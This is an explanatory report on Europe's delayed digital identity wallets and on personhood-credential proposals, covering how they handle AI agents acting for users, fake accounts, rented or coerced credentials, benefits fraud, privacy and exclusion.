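EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that can hold documents such as an identity card or driving licence, and using it is voluntary. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), public services that require electronic identification must accept the wallets from the end of 2026. Some private companies must do so a year later.

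Most states will miss the deadline. Only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a senior Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would be on time, partly because the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements.

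Both statements could be right, because a country can release an app before it is complete or certified. The tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* lists Denmark as "Live / Pending" but notes that its app doesn't yet do everything a wallet should. On 26 October the tracker counted three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots across 37 jurisdictions, ten of them outside the EU.

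Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late, according to *d-you* (2026), a press release from its digital ministry (BMDS). The first version will have limited functions, and users will need the PIN for their electronic identity card (Heeger and Steiner, *Das Soll-alles-können-Projekt*, 2026). Anyone who has forgotten that PIN will have to replace it first. Latvia expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Estonia, often seen as a model of digital government, only began looking for a supplier in May 2026 and expects to take about a year to sign a contract.

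The software also needs work. At a Commission test event in late 2025, 74% of tests between participants' products succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the Commission's reference version did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

### An agent inside its principal's quota

None of these designs requires a website to work out whether a person or an agent is using it. In the Clear Human Web, an agent uses its principal's tokens, so her quota covers both her visits and the agent's, and the site can't tell them apart. If she has five tokens for the month, each token opens a one-hour session, and the site allows ten pages a minute, she and her agent can load at most 3,000 pages on that site. The agent can also use up her tokens, or lose her a session by breaking the rate limit.

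PACT would let an agent carry its user's credentials in the same way, so the user would answer for its behaviour. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could endorse it. The site would then rely on the company to limit what each customer does.

Adler and colleagues add that a site could tell that several agents act for the same person without learning that person's name, and could suspend all of them if one caused harm.

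Britain's driving-test agency could allow each learner, say, 20 searches a day instead of banning automated searches. A learner could then look for a cancelled test herself or have an agent do it. The limit also would not shut out a blind user whose screen reader looks like a bot, as long as it left her enough searches to find a slot.

However, a token doesn't show what the agent may do once it has access. The agency would still need a delegation credential or a separate approval from the learner to let the agent search for a test but not cancel one.

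### How many people a thousand accounts need

If a website accepts one issuer and allows each person *k* accounts, anyone who wants *N* accounts needs the credentials of at least *N*/*k* people. If the site accepts several issuers, a person who enrols with all of them can use the full allowance from each.

Credentials may also be for sale. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people, in which the median price was $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around authentication. That isn't the price of a rented personhood credential, but it allows a rough calculation. The table assumes that $25 buys everything one person can obtain:

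| Issuers accepted | Accounts per person at each issuer | People needed for 1,000 accounts | Total cost | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | $25,000 | $25.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | $5,000 | $5.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 334 | $8,350 | $8.35 |
| 3 | 5 | 67 | $1,675 | $1.68 |

The case in the first row would deter most people who want a college email address for the discounts. The case in the last row might not, even though the site's rules may look only slightly more generous. Sites have good reasons to be generous, such as letting people keep their work and private accounts separate, but generous rules also help fraudsters.

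The limit on accounts per person also has to hold over time. In the Clear Human Web, people get new tokens each period, and a site can't tell from a token whether its holder has visited before. If a college opened one account per token and the issuer gave each person one token a month, 100 people could open 1,000 accounts in ten months. To prevent this, the college would need a lasting pseudonym for each applicant, as in Adler and colleagues' proposal. Porcelli treats such pseudonyms as a later improvement.

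European wallets can't yet enforce even the monthly limit on tokens. An issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but the user can repeatedly delete the pseudonym, get a new one, and collect another allowance. European officials consider a fix necessary in the long run, but the current design doesn't support one.

Finally, the calculation holds only if issuers are honest. An issuer that signs tokens without checking anyone lets in unlimited fake people until websites stop accepting its key.

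### Rented, stolen and coerced credentials

Idena, an earlier system, verified people by having them take tests at the same time, so that nobody could take two. According to research that Porcelli cites, organisers still recruited participants and controlled their keys, at best paying them for access, and by May 2022 just 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

A limit of one account per person makes renting out an account less attractive, because the person who rents it out can't use the site herself. That matters little to someone who never planned to use the site. The straw students in the aid frauds let others use their own names, which are more valuable than an account, for a fee.

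Regular checks that the original holder still has the credential would interrupt long rentals. They wouldn't stop what Adler and colleagues call "authentication farms", where people verify an account and then hand it over. Cryptographers have proposed harsher deterrents, such as tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret key, but these remain theoretical.

Someone whose credential is stolen needs a way to cancel it and get a replacement. If this is too easy, people could falsely report a credential stolen and end up with two, but if it is too hard, someone who loses her phone may lose access to every service that requires the credential. In the Clear Human Web, tokens already issued would stay valid until the end of the period, so a thief could keep using them after the victim noticed the theft.

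Coercion is harder to deal with. A violent partner or an employer who makes someone unlock her phone gets genuine tokens from a real person. The privacy protections could then harm her, because the issuer couldn't give her a list of the accounts opened with her tokens. Shorter periods would limit the damage, but she would have to enrol more often.

### Fake accounts, hoarded appointments and stolen benefits

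Personhood credentials work best against mass account creation. If Lane Community College had required a separate one for each application, whoever sent it about 1,000 applications in one weekend would have needed about 1,000 people, however good their software was. The credentials also suit public consultations, since a government can count comments without knowing who wrote them. Bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, according to Adler and colleagues.

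Appointment hoarding also depends on one person posing as many. The resellers of British driving test slots needed only learners' licence numbers, which are easy to copy. To use a learner's credential, they would need her phone or her cooperation. Learners who wanted a reseller's help could still lend their credentials.

A thief who claims benefits in someone else's name is a real person, so he can use his own personhood credential to prove that he is human and then enter his victim's name and Social Security number. The program can't use the credential to expose him, because it is designed not to reveal its holder's identity.

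Allowing only one claim per credential would at least make a large ring recruit more people, but renting their credentials would cost little compared with the payout. At $25, a rented credential would cost about 1% of a $2,000 student aid refund and less than 0.1% of the $29,000 average for the suspect multistate unemployment claims.

Pseudonyms could even hide some of this fraud. If a thief filed claims in two states, each state would see a different pseudonym and neither would know about the other's claim. The states could agree to count as a single service, so that the thief had the same pseudonym in both, but that would reduce the privacy the system promises.

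A program that pays money has to identify each claimant anyway, so that it can check their income and earlier claims and recover money it shouldn't have paid. Once it has established that the claimant is a particular real person, separate proof that they are a person adds almost nothing.

The European wallets could help more if applicants used them to show an agency their names and dates of birth. A thief with leaked personal data would then also need to get the victim's wallet or trick the state into issuing him one in her name. The United States has no such national wallet, though Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on digital driver's licences. An agency that accepted those licences directly would get the name it needs.

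### Privacy and exclusion

Many people will doubt that a credential from their government is anonymous, and some of the doubt is justified. A state that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, would know who had collected tokens and how often. It could also stop someone from getting more tokens by revoking her identity data. Porcelli replies that the state still couldn't see which sites she visited, and that the tokens she already had would work until the period ended. That protects her privacy, but a dissident whose data was revoked would still lose access a month later.

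Websites could still recognise people by their network address or browser fingerprint. Porcelli proposes sending the traffic through Tor, a network that hides the user's address. Adler and colleagues accept that their credentials don't prevent this tracking. They also warn that a dishonest site could ask for a photograph of an identity document by pretending to renew a credential.

People who choose not to have a credential could come under suspicion. An agent without one would look suspicious for the same reason as an agent that doesn't sign its requests. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit, but they recognise that the effect could also discredit honest speech by people who stay anonymous. To address this, they propose offering several issuers and keeping the credential optional for the basic service.

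A ban can also do more harm when nobody can open a second account. Someone a website wrongly suspends today can often register again, but a personhood credential would stop her as effectively as it stops a fraudster. Adler and colleagues want sites to make their rules clear in advance. A public agency would also need an appeals process, because an applicant can't take her claim to a competitor.

Around 850 million people have no official identity document. Adler and colleagues argue that issuers that don't require one could give credentials to some of these people, who could then use online services that are closed to them today. The Clear Human Web couldn't do this because it starts from a state document. Porcelli acknowledges that it also shuts out residents of countries outside the EU and people without a suitable device.

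PACT raises a similar problem. The blog post *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that Tor users and people with less common browsers may have no company to vouch for them. It also predicts that fraudsters will farm tokens and that websites will respond by demanding approved hardware. Like the post, Mozilla opposes hardware checks because they give device makers control over who can use the web. Mozilla says that people without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so they would be no worse off than now.

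But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. A fraudster could skip the endorsement and use the same fallback. If a site made the fallback harder, it would also shut out some of the people who had no other way in. A benefits agency can offer them a telephone line or an office with staff to look into each case, but it has to pay those staff, and callers still have to prove who they are.
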